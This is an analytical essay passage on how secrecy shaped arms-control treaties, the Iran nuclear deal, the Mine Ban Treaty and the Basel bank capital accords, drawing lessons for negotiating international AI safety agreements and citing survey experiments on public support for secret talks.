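This is close to the trap that the theories of posturing describe, but the two sides had already tried negotiating privately, holding ten closed meetings in January 1963 and exchanging lists of seismic stations. Then the Soviets ended the meetings and returned to the larger Geneva conference. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meetings, American officials thought the Soviets hoped other countries there would press the United States to give way.

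Privacy may have failed because no number of inspections was acceptable to both sides. In ADST (2016), a collection of diplomats' interviews, James Goodby, an American official who worked on the talks, recalls that the Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty with three inspections. He and his colleagues hoped that five might be enough, but the Soviets would not go above three. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets did not overlap. Khrushchev also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to an audience. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". Publicity made compromise harder, but it was probably not what prevented a full ban.

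### Ten days in Moscow

Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections when he met the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, in July 1963. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the Western promise not to spy with a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. The negotiators turned to a partial ban, covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. In private, the Americans gave up a clause on peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviets accepted one that let a country withdraw from the treaty. The negotiators initialed the treaty ten days after the talks began.

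Secrecy may not explain this speed, because most of the bargain was already public. The United States and Britain had presented a draft of the partial ban at Geneva in August 1962. Kennedy announced in June 1963 that he was willing to stop testing in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev endorsed a partial ban in a speech three weeks later. The Moscow talks settled the wording of an idea that both leaders had publicly backed. Khrushchev also had other motives. Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* put his quarrel with China first, while Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* notes that most people credit the Cuban missile crisis.

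The treaty was strict about the tests it covered. The superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, many in the atmosphere, and gave up atmospheric tests for good. But its coverage was poor, since underground testing became routine, and France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere. Verification was easy because the negotiators had left out the tests that were hard to detect. The clearest benefit was less fallout for people who had taken no part in the talks. A 2001 US government study that Burr and Montford cite tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths.

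### The submarines that went missing

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in Helsinki in November 1969 (Russian Life, 2007), with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation. They soon stalled because the Soviet Union wanted to start with anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, while the United States wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time.

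In January 1971, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, an ABM agreement tied to a freeze on offensive weapons. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* says Kissinger and Nixon used this back channel to break the deadlock and get around the government's own agencies, and that they did not tell senior national security officials. In May, the two governments announced that they would pursue both limits together, a real achievement after more than a year of stalemate.

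The secrecy also caused confusion. That same month, Smith's Soviet counterpart began accepting an American proposal that Smith had never heard of. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that "apparently our channel is not working properly", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their conversation. When Smith learned of the deal, he worried about how allies would react. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Smith also noted that Kissinger, by his own account, had asked Dobrynin for what amounted to a commitment to "go for a deal" before the details were agreed.

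One of those details was whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines, which the Soviet Union was building quickly. Smith's delegation had wanted to limit them. Kissinger left the matter open with Dobrynin, and the Soviets took this to mean that submarines were excluded. American officials then spent much of the next year trying to get them included. Kissinger succeeded in the spring of 1972, but in return he accepted a higher limit for the Soviet Union. The final agreement allowed it up to 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles, compared with 44 submarines and 710 missiles for the United States.

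Smith and Raymond Garthoff, another member of the delegation, later argued that the back channel had wasted bargaining power. They said the United States had to bargain to recover something it should never have put in doubt, and that the ceiling it got was so high that it hardly restrained Soviet plans. Both men had been excluded from the back channel, so they were not neutral, and nobody can know whether the Soviets would have accepted a lower number. But their argument is plausible because so few people could have caught the mistake. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger says he helped design his own instructions and that Nixon was not interested in the technical details of SALT.

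Congress still influenced the terms. Five days before the signing, in a *Backchannel Message* (1972) to Smith, Kissinger rejected a Soviet claim to have 48 modern submarines already. The real figure was about 41 to 43, and a higher starting point would have let the Soviets build up to their ceiling while scrapping fewer old vessels. Kissinger called some retirement of older submarines "imperative for Congressional reasons". Legislators could thus strengthen the terms without seeing the talks, because they would read the terms later.

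SALT I produced two agreements, one much stricter than the other. The ABM Treaty sharply limited a kind of weapon both countries wanted to build. The freeze on offensive missiles constrained the United States much less. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American brief defending the deal, the country had no plans for more land-based launchers. It was instead fitting its Minuteman missiles with several warheads each, which would raise their total from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100, and the freeze allowed this. Verification was good because satellites could count silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the race to add them continued.

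The hidden record caused trouble again in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defenses in space. Its lawyers decided that the ABM Treaty permitted this, relying partly on negotiating records that the public had not seen. The National Security Archive reports that participants in SALT I sharply criticized the new reading, and the Clinton administration dropped it. The lawyers might have made the same argument if the record had been public, but the Senate would have known from the start what the negotiators had told each other.

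### From Oman to the Iran deal

Six world powers had been negotiating with Iran over its nuclear program for years with little success when American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012. Jake Sullivan, then a State Department official, describes taking part in a first meeting that July in the Obama Oral History. After a round of formal talks in Kazakhstan in February 2013, two members of the US team went secretly to Oman to join Sullivan and William Burns, the deputy secretary of state (Al-Monitor, 2017).

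Few people knew about the talks between the United States and Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Salehi, told Al-Monitor (2015) that Hassan Rouhani learned of them only after winning the presidency in June 2013. The Americans hid them from Israel and from other governments in the negotiations, according to The Washington Times (2013). The Associated Press received a tip about the March meeting almost immediately but couldn't confirm it, and the White House disputed parts of the account, according to MPR News' *How the Iran deal happened* (2013).

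American and Iranian officials met secretly at least five times from March 2013, and at the last meeting they settled the outline of an interim deal (The New Daily's *How it happened* (2013)). In November, Iran accepted curbs on enriching uranium in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Secrecy seems to have let two governments without diplomatic relations explore a compromise before their hardliners could attack it. But the other powers still had to agree to the outline. France objected in Geneva that an early draft was too soft on a reactor at Arak, and the final version was stricter about it. In this case, including more governments improved the content and delayed the deal by only about two weeks.

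Negotiators took until July 2015 to turn the outline into a lasting agreement. The talks were publicly known, but the bargaining remained private. The governments published the full text. The agreement made Iran remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. It also allowed unusually thorough inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It compares well with either Cold War treaty on strictness and verification. Its coverage was narrower, because it left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. Israel and the Gulf states complained that they would bear the risks of a bargain they had no say in.

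The published text of the Iran nuclear deal left out how the IAEA would investigate suspected past weapons work, including at Parchin, a military site. The IAEA had agreed the procedures separately with Iran and kept them confidential, as it normally does with its arrangements with individual countries. Critics in Congress called them secret side deals. The Associated Press then published a draft suggesting that Iranians would collect the samples at Parchin themselves. The IAEA said its procedures were sound, and later confirmed that Iranian experts had taken samples without its inspectors present. Confidentiality may well have made it easier for Iran to allow any access to the site. It also meant that outsiders had to rely on the IAEA's assurance that the check was sound, on the issue that worried them most.

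President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within its limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. Trump's main complaints were that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Both were clear from the public text, so hidden content does not explain the withdrawal. A lack of support at home explains more. The deal was a political commitment that Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty. In September 2015 only 42 senators voted to protect it from a resolution of disapproval, while a treaty would have needed 67 votes in favor. The back channel had helped the two governments find acceptable terms, but it could not secure the Senate's support.

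### A ban written with the campaigners in the room

Governments negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty in almost the opposite way. The usual forum, the Conference on Disarmament, works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return within 14 months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The invitation surprised the governments present, only about 50 of which supported the idea, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

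Austria drafted the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, and 111 countries discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997. In June, 97 of the 154 countries at a Brussels conference endorsed the main terms (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*). Campaign groups, UN agencies and the Red Cross attended the final talks in Oslo in September, where Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, compared the mood to "a big family reunion". The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protect South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. According to Peace Magazine, which gives the campaigners' side, the campaigners were cheering governments that had resisted pressure for exceptions that would have made the treaty ineffective.

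The Mine Ban Treaty has strict terms. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time for clearance. Its coverage is much weaker. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave because of the threat from Russia. Verification relies mainly on members' yearly reports on themselves. There are no routine inspections, although campaign groups publish their own survey of who complies. The costs fall heavily on poor countries with many mines to clear, but richer members are supposed to help.

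Openness probably helped to keep exceptions out, because a delegate who proposed one had to do so in front of people who had lost limbs to mines. The rules at Oslo also helped, since governments had to endorse a total ban to take a full part and could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. Much of the treaty's strictness therefore comes from who took part, because the countries most likely to weaken it had largely ruled themselves out. In 1996, a conference that worked by consensus had restricted mines instead of banning them, and the United States, Russia, China and India all eventually joined that agreement.

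A strict landmine treaty can still do much good without the major powers, because most of the victims live elsewhere and each mine that a member destroys can no longer injure anyone. A strict nuclear test ban without either superpower would have been nearly useless in 1963, because it would have covered hardly any tests.

### Publishing the limits and sharing the data in private

Arms control treaties often differ from both the Oman talks and the Mine Ban Treaty in what they keep secret. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The governments published the treaty and the rules for inspections. Twice a year they also exchanged detailed lists of their missiles, bombers and bases, but they withheld much of this information from the public, who saw mainly the totals.

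The inspections were designed to protect secrets too. Each side could carry out up to 18 a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so inspectors could count them without learning how they worked.

Checking one missile at a time can still deter cheating. If a fifth of a country's missiles secretly carried an extra warhead, one random check would have a 20% chance of finding one. Ten checks would have a chance of

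1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed lists of their nuclear forces but kept those lists from the public. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The public could easily understand a refusal to admit inspectors, but it would have had almost no way to judge a dispute about what the lists contained.

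### How far AI resembles the nuclear cases

The US-China talks on AI resemble these negotiations in several ways. A few countries and companies build the most capable models, so a deal among them could cover most of the danger. Even a strict deal that left them out would be more like a test ban without the superpowers. These countries and companies also have secrets to protect. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover his weakness, and any government or company that is further behind than its rivals believe could have the same fear. Verification is also hard, because training a dangerous model may look much like ordinary computing from outside a data center, just as a small underground test looked like an earthquake.

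Because of that last similarity, negotiators may be tempted to copy the test ban and cover only what is easy to check. They might regulate the public release of models, which everyone can see, and leave out the models that companies use internally. Such an agreement could still be worth having, as the partial test ban was. But if they made that choice in private, outsiders might never learn whether they left out internal models because verification was impossible or because including them was inconvenient for someone.

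AI agreements differ from SALT I in a major way because private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas the governments that signed SALT I controlled the missiles. A government would have to impose the terms on companies at home, probably through a law or contract that the companies could read and challenge. The companies also know more about their models than most officials do, so a back channel that excluded them could repeat Kissinger's mistake with the submarines. Relying on them, however, would make it easier for them to shape the terms in their own favor.

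AI also changes much faster than missiles. The SALT I freeze lasted five years and covered objects that took years to build. Even in arms control, knowledge about verification could change during the talks. In 1958 scientists from both sides agreed in Geneva that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. New data soon wrongly persuaded American officials that the scientists had been too optimistic, and the argument over inspections got worse. An AI agreement would need some way to revise its tests without renegotiating the whole agreement. Under New START, a private commission of the two governments could adjust technical procedures, but not the main limits, without another Senate vote. Technical procedures and main limits are harder to separate in AI, because changing how inspectors test a model can change which models pass.

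## Did closed meetings let banks write the Basel capital rules?

Bank regulators have struggled for decades to separate technical procedures from the main limits. International rules set how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, but the amount depends on how the bank measures its risks. Few people outside banking follow arguments about measurement, so banks have a good opportunity to weaken a strict rule without anybody noticing.

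The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and other regulators that meets behind closed doors in Basel, Switzerland. It began in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank, set off an international banking crisis. Its agreements, known as accords, are not legally binding, and each country decides how to put them into its own rules. Even so, Barr and Miller (2006) report in *Global Administrative Law* that more than 100 countries adopted the 1988 accord. Many had little choice, because foreign markets, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank expected it.

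### What a capital requirement does

Capital is mostly money that shareholders have put into a bank or left there. Unlike a deposit, the bank doesn't have to pay it back. The 1988 accord, or Basel I, set the minimum at

capital = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset.

The risk weight was 100% for a loan to a company and zero for a government bond. A bank with $100 million of company loans therefore needed $8 million of capital and could borrow the other $92 million. Its shareholders would bear the first $8 million of any losses on the loans. If the bank lost $10 million, depositors or the taxpayers who protect them would bear the remaining $2 million.

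If regulators cut the risk weight to 50%, the bank needs only $4 million of capital, and a $5 million loss is enough to make it insolvent. In good years, though, its shareholders do better. A profit of $1 million is a 12.5% return on $8 million but a 25% return on $4 million, less the interest on the extra borrowing. Banks therefore have a strong reason to argue for lower risk weights, which reduce the capital they need without changing the 8% requirement.

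### A deal that kept the banks out

Basel I grew out of talks between American and British regulators. A 1983 US law required the Federal Reserve's chairman and the treasury secretary to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital. According to *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012), the American regulators also wanted to protect American banks from Japanese competition.

US and British regulators agreed on a common standard in private and announced it in January 1987. Japan and the other members of the committee then had good reason to join, because their banks wanted to keep doing business in New York and London. The committee published a draft that December and the accord in July 1988. Barr and Miller describe the meetings as closed, with little or no transparency, and cite another scholar who called the result a "fait accompli".

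Keeping the talks secret from banks may have helped. Banks facing a stricter rule can warn their government that they will lose business to foreign rivals. That is often true if one country acts alone, but the argument is much weaker once the rivals face the same rule. If banks had heard about the talks early, banks in each country could have used this warning to stop their own government before the other government had committed.

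The accord made banks safer for a while. Lall says that capital levels rose sharply after it took effect in the early 1990s. But the threat of losing access to New York and London may have mattered more than secrecy, and keeping the banks out didn't help the regulators spot flaws in their formula. Basel I required the same capital for a loan to a blue-chip company as for a customer's overdraft, so banks had an incentive to move into riskier lending that paid more. They also got assets off their books through securitization, which means packaging loans and selling them to investors. By the late 1990s capital levels were falling again. Bankers could have warned the regulators about these loopholes, but they had good reason to keep quiet.

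### How the largest banks won the use of their own models

In September 1998 the committee announced a review of the accord. The new version, Basel II, was supposed to keep at least as much capital in the banking system, let banks compete on equal terms and cover risks that Basel I had missed. The text published in June 2004 let the largest banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. Smaller banks, which couldn't afford such models, would use fixed risk weights linked to borrowers' grades from credit rating agencies.

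Lall argues that the large banks won the right to use their own models because they reached the regulators first. They lobbied through the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents major American and European banks. In 1995 its managing director, Charles Dallara, met the Basel Committee's chairman at a social occasion, and they agreed to start confidential discussions between banks and regulators. By November 1997, ten months before the committee announced its review, the IIF was pressing for the use of banks' own models.

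The regulators were skeptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and the committee's first public paper, in June 1999, covered the idea in only a few paragraphs. By the middle of 2000, according to Lall, every member had accepted the idea, and the second paper, in January 2001, set out the approach in detail. Most small banks got involved only after that. The vice-president of an American community banking association recalled that the modeling approach was by then "already set in stone". When five developing countries complained at a closed meeting in 2002, the committee's chairman accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

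Lall reports that the fourth official impact study, which covered American banks, estimated that required capital would fall by an average of 15.5% for banks using their own models. The fifth, in 2006, estimated a fall of up to 26.7% for such banks and a rise of 1.7% for banks using the fixed weights. In the earlier example, a large bank's $8 million requirement would fall to as little as $5.9 million, while a small rival's would rise to $8.1 million. On these estimates, Basel II would have failed its first two aims. However, the estimates used the banks' own data from fairly calm years, when a model that relies on recent losses may make lending look safer than it is.

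Banks also won lighter treatment for loans packaged into securities. In 1999 the committee proposed a risk weight of 20% for the securities with the safest ratings. By 2004 it had cut this to 7% for banks using their own models, which reduced the capital required for $100 million of these securities from $1.6 million to $560,000. Rated securities of this kind then caused some of the worst losses of the 2008 financial crisis. One former committee member said that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks" when explaining why the committee had been too lenient on banks' trading.

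Lall shows a close match between what the IIF asked for and what it got. But the committee had its own reasons to want finer measurements of risk, since Basel I's crude weights had caused real trouble. Secrecy also explains less of the match than it might seem to, because the 1999 paper was public and mentioned the models, and the IIF published a report promoting them in February 2000. A community bank with someone assigned to follow these publications could have objected a year before the second draft.

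Basel I's negotiators worked more secretly than Basel II's but produced the stricter rule. They kept their early talks from the banks as well as the public, whereas the largest banks had private access to the Basel II process before anyone else was paying attention. Two accords are too few to prove much, but secrecy may do less harm when it also excludes the firms being regulated.

### Access without influence

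*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012), a study of Basel II that draws on archives and interviews with participants, found that private lobbyists had unprecedented access to the policymakers but did not always have influence. When they did, they sometimes made the rules stricter. Banks compete with each other, so some may favor stricter rules for their rivals. For example, a credit unions' association later supported a binding surcharge on the largest banks, which its own members would not have had to pay.

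The argument over operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud and computer failures, supports Young's view. Banks generally opposed a capital charge for it. The committee removed a proposed minimum and gave supervisors more discretion, but it kept the charge.

Groups with early access to the committee did not always get their way, either. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, objected that the 2001 draft would reduce lending to small businesses, and the committee lowered the capital charge on such loans the following year. This is consistent with Lall's theory, because he expects early access to be decisive only when nobody at home can effectively reject the deal. He thinks legislatures can rarely reject bank capital rules, even if they formally have to approve them, because the rules are so technical. But Schröder understood how the draft would affect German firms, and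 Germany's cooperation mattered.

Banks may also have influenced the rules through their own countries' regulators. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked records of the Basel Committee's votes, along with public speeches, to study Basel II and III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. The regulator might have been obeying the bank, or both might have worried that the proposal would damage the national economy. Without the leak, outsiders could not have seen how their countries' regulators voted.

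### The case that the process was accountable

Barr and Miller argue that the Basel Committee had become much more open since 1988 and was not a secretive club beyond anybody's control. It published three full drafts of Basel II, put the replies it received on its website and released its impact studies. It also changed the drafts on many points that people had raised, although Barr and Miller admit they can't tell how much of this was due to the replies and how much to arguments among the regulators.

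They put even more weight on what happened in each country. American regulators asked the public both how to apply the accord and what position to take in the negotiations. The regulators also disagreed openly with each other. The comptroller of the currency, who supervises national banks, attacked the draft's complexity, and the agency that insures deposits warned that it would let banks hold too little capital. Congress held hearings, but these are a weak form of control because the Federal Reserve doesn't depend on Congress for money.

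These checks had some effect. American regulators planned to require the new approach only for about ten of the largest banks, and in 2005 they delayed it because the fourth impact study had shown a much bigger fall in capital than they expected. But they did not drop the models. Critics could slow the accord down because the American process was open, but by then the large banks had already settled its basic design with the committee.

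### Basel III and the return of public attention

The 2008 financial crisis made bank capital a political issue. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, told the Basel Committee to produce stricter rules by the end of 2010. This put politicians in charge instead of central bankers, who were the industry's best contacts. Dallara complained that political forces were driving the reforms and that central bankers "have been marginalized in their role".

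The committee published its proposals that December. Economies then began to recover, and public anger faded. The committee's members worked out the details in closed subgroups while the IIF campaigned against the proposals. The IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the main rich economies by 3.1% by 2015. A study by the committee and another international body estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. Even so, the regulators decided against a much higher requirement.

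The final accord raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, or 7% with an extra buffer. It also introduced a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and so doesn't depend on a bank's models. The committee set this ratio at only 3%, which lets a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital. It did not plan to make the ratio binding until at least 2018.

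Lall's description of Basel III as another failure seems too harsh, since he mostly compares it with the reformers' hopes. It was clearly stricter than Basel II. It also included several demanding new tools that the industry had strongly opposed (Commain 2022). Lall expected the surcharge on the largest banks to be non-binding, but the United States later made its version compulsory. The sequence of events still suggests that public attention helped get strict proposals considered, and that banks regained influence when that attention faded. The economic recovery makes this harder to judge, because regulators may have sincerely worried about choking off lending.

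### A weaker rule, proposed in public

The United States has still not adopted the last parts of Basel III. According to Banking Dive, regulators tried twice to adopt versions that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements, first by 19% and then by 9%. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) says the 2023 plan differed significantly from the international text and failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it.

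Regulators issued new proposals on March 19, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Loosening the reins*, the part that implements Basel III would on its own raise capital requirements by about 1.4% on average for some banks. But the whole package, combined with planned changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, would cut the largest banks' requirements for the best-quality capital by 4.8%. The regulators' announcement, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), says capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis.

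Michael Barr, who co-wrote the 2006 defense of the Basel process, is now a Federal Reserve governor and cast the only vote on its seven-member board against the proposals. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counts more than 20 significant ways in which they are weaker than Basel III. One concerns banks' models of their trading risks. Basel III uses a standard formula to limit how far these models can reduce a bank's capital requirement. The American proposal drops that limit and makes the formula a cap instead, so a bank could use either its model or the formula, whichever requires less capital.

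However, the proposals would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for ordinary lending (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). Permission to use those models was the main concession that the IIF won in Basel II. On December 1, 2026, Schroeder reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year.

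Secrecy can't explain much of this. The Federal Reserve's board discussed the proposals in an open meeting and published a transcript (*Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). The banks had campaigned fiercely and publicly against the 2023 plan (Bloomberg Government, *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*, 2026). Whether the result is capture is also debatable, because voters had elected a president who favored deregulation, and critics of the 2023 plan argued that it would make borrowing more expensive. Openness did provide Barr's list, which lets people see how the proposals differ from the accord.

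### How capture works

This can happen without bribery, starting when regulators need information that only the firms have. Banks know what happened to their own loans, so they supply the data for impact studies, and under Basel II they supplied the models too. Regulators who depend on firms for facts find it harder to resist the firms' conclusions. Regulators had evidence against some of the models and accepted them anyway. In early 1999, as the committee was drafting Basel II, Bankers Trust reported that on five days in one quarter, its losses exceeded a level that its model predicted they would exceed on one day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the expected number of such days was less than one.

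Officials who need information early will ask people they know, before anyone else has a draft to read. Cleared advisers in American trade policy have the same kind of head start, as do the large AI companies that saw the White House framework in advance. By the time a draft is public, regulators have put years into it and firms may have spent heavily on systems to comply with it, so a fundamental objection looks like sabotage. Low public attention also makes it easier for insiders to influence a rule, because politicians gain little by defending one that few people have heard of.

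Careers that span banking and regulation help determine whom officials know. A New York Federal Reserve official who worked on Basel III had been head of regulatory policy at the investment bank Merrill Lynch until 2008. Jacques de Larosière, a former governor of the Bank of France, wrote an official report in 2009 calling for more capital, then joined the IIF and warned that too many new requirements could be "lethal". But such ties don't determine the outcome. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Basel Committee until 1988, co-founded the IIF, and Basel I still raised banks' capital. Officials who have never worked with banks may also struggle to regulate them.

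An AI agreement could easily repeat Basel's mistake of letting banks measure risk with their own models. If it required strict safeguards for any AI system above a certain level of danger but let each developer measure that danger with its own tests, fewer and fewer systems could be subject to the safeguards, even if the written requirements stayed as strict.

### When most of the replies come from banks

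Anyone can comment on a published draft, but some people have more reason to than others. Barr and Miller counted the replies to the Basel II consultations.

| Consultation | Replies | Who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 1999 | More than 200 | Banks, industry associations and others |
| Basel Committee, 2001 | 259 | Mostly large industry players, with one community group |
| Basel Committee, 2003 | 187 | Mostly banks and industry groups |
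| American regulators, 2003 | 125 | Mostly industry, with more than 25 community organizations |
| American regulators, detailed guidance | 18 | Almost all large banks |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lower risk weight saves each of ten banks $100 million a year and costs each of 300 million people $5 a year in added risk of a bailout. The public loses $1.5 billion a year and the banks gain $1 billion, so the change does more harm than good. But each bank can afford a team of specialists to argue for it, while nobody would read the 541-page draft from 2001 to save $5.

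A consultation can help the firms by giving them another chance to ask for changes. The IIF, SIFMA and a third industry association sent a joint letter on the American proposals on June 18, 2026, the last day for comments (SIFMA, 2026). Jeremy Kress, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the proposed cuts were "just an opening bid" and might grow after the banks had commented. Critics take part too. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial rules, warned that many of the largest banks would face less than half the effective requirement that applies to many community banks. But such groups are few and usually have far less money than the banks.

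Still, the replies in the table suggest that outsiders take part when they can see how a rule would affect something they know about and can take it up with their own government. The community organizations that wrote to American regulators were mostly concerned about the effect on investments that serve the public, such as those in community development, and they were dealing with their own government instead of a committee in Switzerland.

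The fourth impact study probably had more effect than most of the letters, because it reduced hundreds of pages of rules to one alarming number that a legislator could understand. Regulators negotiating over AI could do something similar by publishing how many existing models would pass or fail each version of a proposed test, and which companies made them. They would need to run the tests themselves or have someone independent do it, because otherwise the companies being tested would supply the numbers.

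## Does secrecy cost an agreement public support?

Few people would read a 541-page draft on bank capital, but people who have never read an agreement can still object to how governments made it. If enough people object, they can change its terms or stop it from taking effect.

People can accept an agreement as legitimate, meaning rightfully made, without approving of its terms. A voter can dislike a tax and still think parliament was entitled to pass it. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of how people respond to different ways of making group decisions, participants' willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. But people don't always separate legitimacy from approval. One participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

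Public support affects an agreement's content most obviously at ratification. ACTA's terms bound nobody because the European Parliament voted against it. Clemens notes that Wilson, who championed open diplomacy, shut Senate Republicans out of drafting the League of Nations Covenant, and that they then refused to approve it. A government that expects to lose a vote can choose a form of agreement that doesn't need one, but its successor can then leave more easily, as the United States left the Iran deal. Negotiators may also change their demands to win public support, as the EU did on investment courts in TTIP.

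After ratification, officials and companies still have to carry out the agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules are more likely to be followed and to survive politically if they match what citizens want. A popular agreement may still be bad, since a government can make a safety rule popular by removing whatever costs voters money.

### An imaginary deal with Australia

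To measure the effect of secrecy alone, researchers need two agreements that differ only in whether they were negotiated in secret, which real negotiations never provide. In July 2017, Juhl and Hilpert (2021, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*) instead asked 2,575 people on a representative German survey panel to rate an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one. Everyone read about one likely benefit and one possible harm. The trade agreement, for example, would probably help the German economy, but environmental groups feared it would increase air pollution.

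The researchers then divided each half at random into three groups. They told the first group that all proposals had gone online immediately, and the second that the talks were secret and the results had gone online only afterward. They told the third nothing about the process. The table gives the approximate chance that a person in each group rated the agreement favorably, which means at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

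| What people heard about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| They were open | 56% | 76% |
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| They were secret | 36% | 57% |

Juhl and Hilpert found that secrecy reduced the chance of a favorable rating by almost 16 percentage points on average. That average also draws on people who heard nothing about the process. Compared directly with open talks, secret talks reduced the chance by about 20 points for both agreements.

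An AI safety agreement is probably more like the environmental deal than the trade agreement, since its purpose is to prevent harm. Openness did not increase support for the environmental deal, perhaps because most people already liked it. A government that said nothing about the process would have won as much support as one that published every proposal, unless the public was told that the talks had been secret. Even then, a majority would have favored the deal, whereas secrecy reduced support for the trade agreement from a majority to a minority.

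Juhl and Hilpert suggest that people take secrecy as a clue about the terms, because fewer observers are there to catch a bad clause. If so, the experiment partly measures what people guessed about the content. Participants also rated how much they approved of the agreement, which is only indirect evidence about its legitimacy. Those who said they personally gained from globalization marked the secret deal down almost as much as those who didn't.

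Secrecy can still be worthwhile even if it reduces public support. In the invented example used earlier, open talks had a 30% chance of reaching agreement and closed talks had a 60% chance. If 90% of openly negotiated deals are ratified, open talks produce a ratified agreement 27% of the time. Closed talks do better than that unless more than 55% of their deals fail to be ratified. Whether a 20-point fall in public support would cause that many failures depends on how popular the deal was before the fall and how closely legislators follow public opinion.

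### Reasons for secrecy that people accept

The German participants heard no reason for the secrecy. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2024) reports a survey experiment on US adults that tested four justifications a government might give: protecting sensitive information, making an agreement more likely, avoiding criticism at home, and avoiding criticism from opponents abroad. People generally disliked secret negotiations, but the first two justifications made them more acceptable. Avoiding criticism at home made them less acceptable.

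According to the theories of posturing, secrecy makes agreement more likely largely because it protects negotiators from criticism at home. The public seems to accept one description of this arrangement and dislike the other, so a minister could honestly defend closed talks by using the description the public accepts. The sensitive-information defense is easier to abuse because outsiders can't check it. Talks about a dangerous flaw in an AI model would involve real secrets, but a company's request for an exemption would usually be sensitive only because it was embarrassing.

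Myrick's earlier *Why So Secretive?* (2020) compares how much secrecy and success matter. It concerns covert action, so it is only a rough guide to negotiations. In three experiments, each with 1,000 US adults, people read about an American intervention against a foreign dictator or in a civil war. They rated the intervention on a seven-point scale, then learned whether it had worked and rated it again.

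Before people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in two of the experiments and by 0.9 in the third, where military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. Once people knew the result, secrecy lowered approval by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, while success raised it by about 1.2. The Americans in these experiments disliked secrecy, especially without a good reason for it, but they cared much more about whether the policy worked.

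That kind of forgiveness might take a long time to come for an AI safety agreement. Legislators would vote on it before anyone knew whether it worked, and its success would mostly mean that accidents didn't happen. Voters would therefore have little to judge it by except the text and the process.

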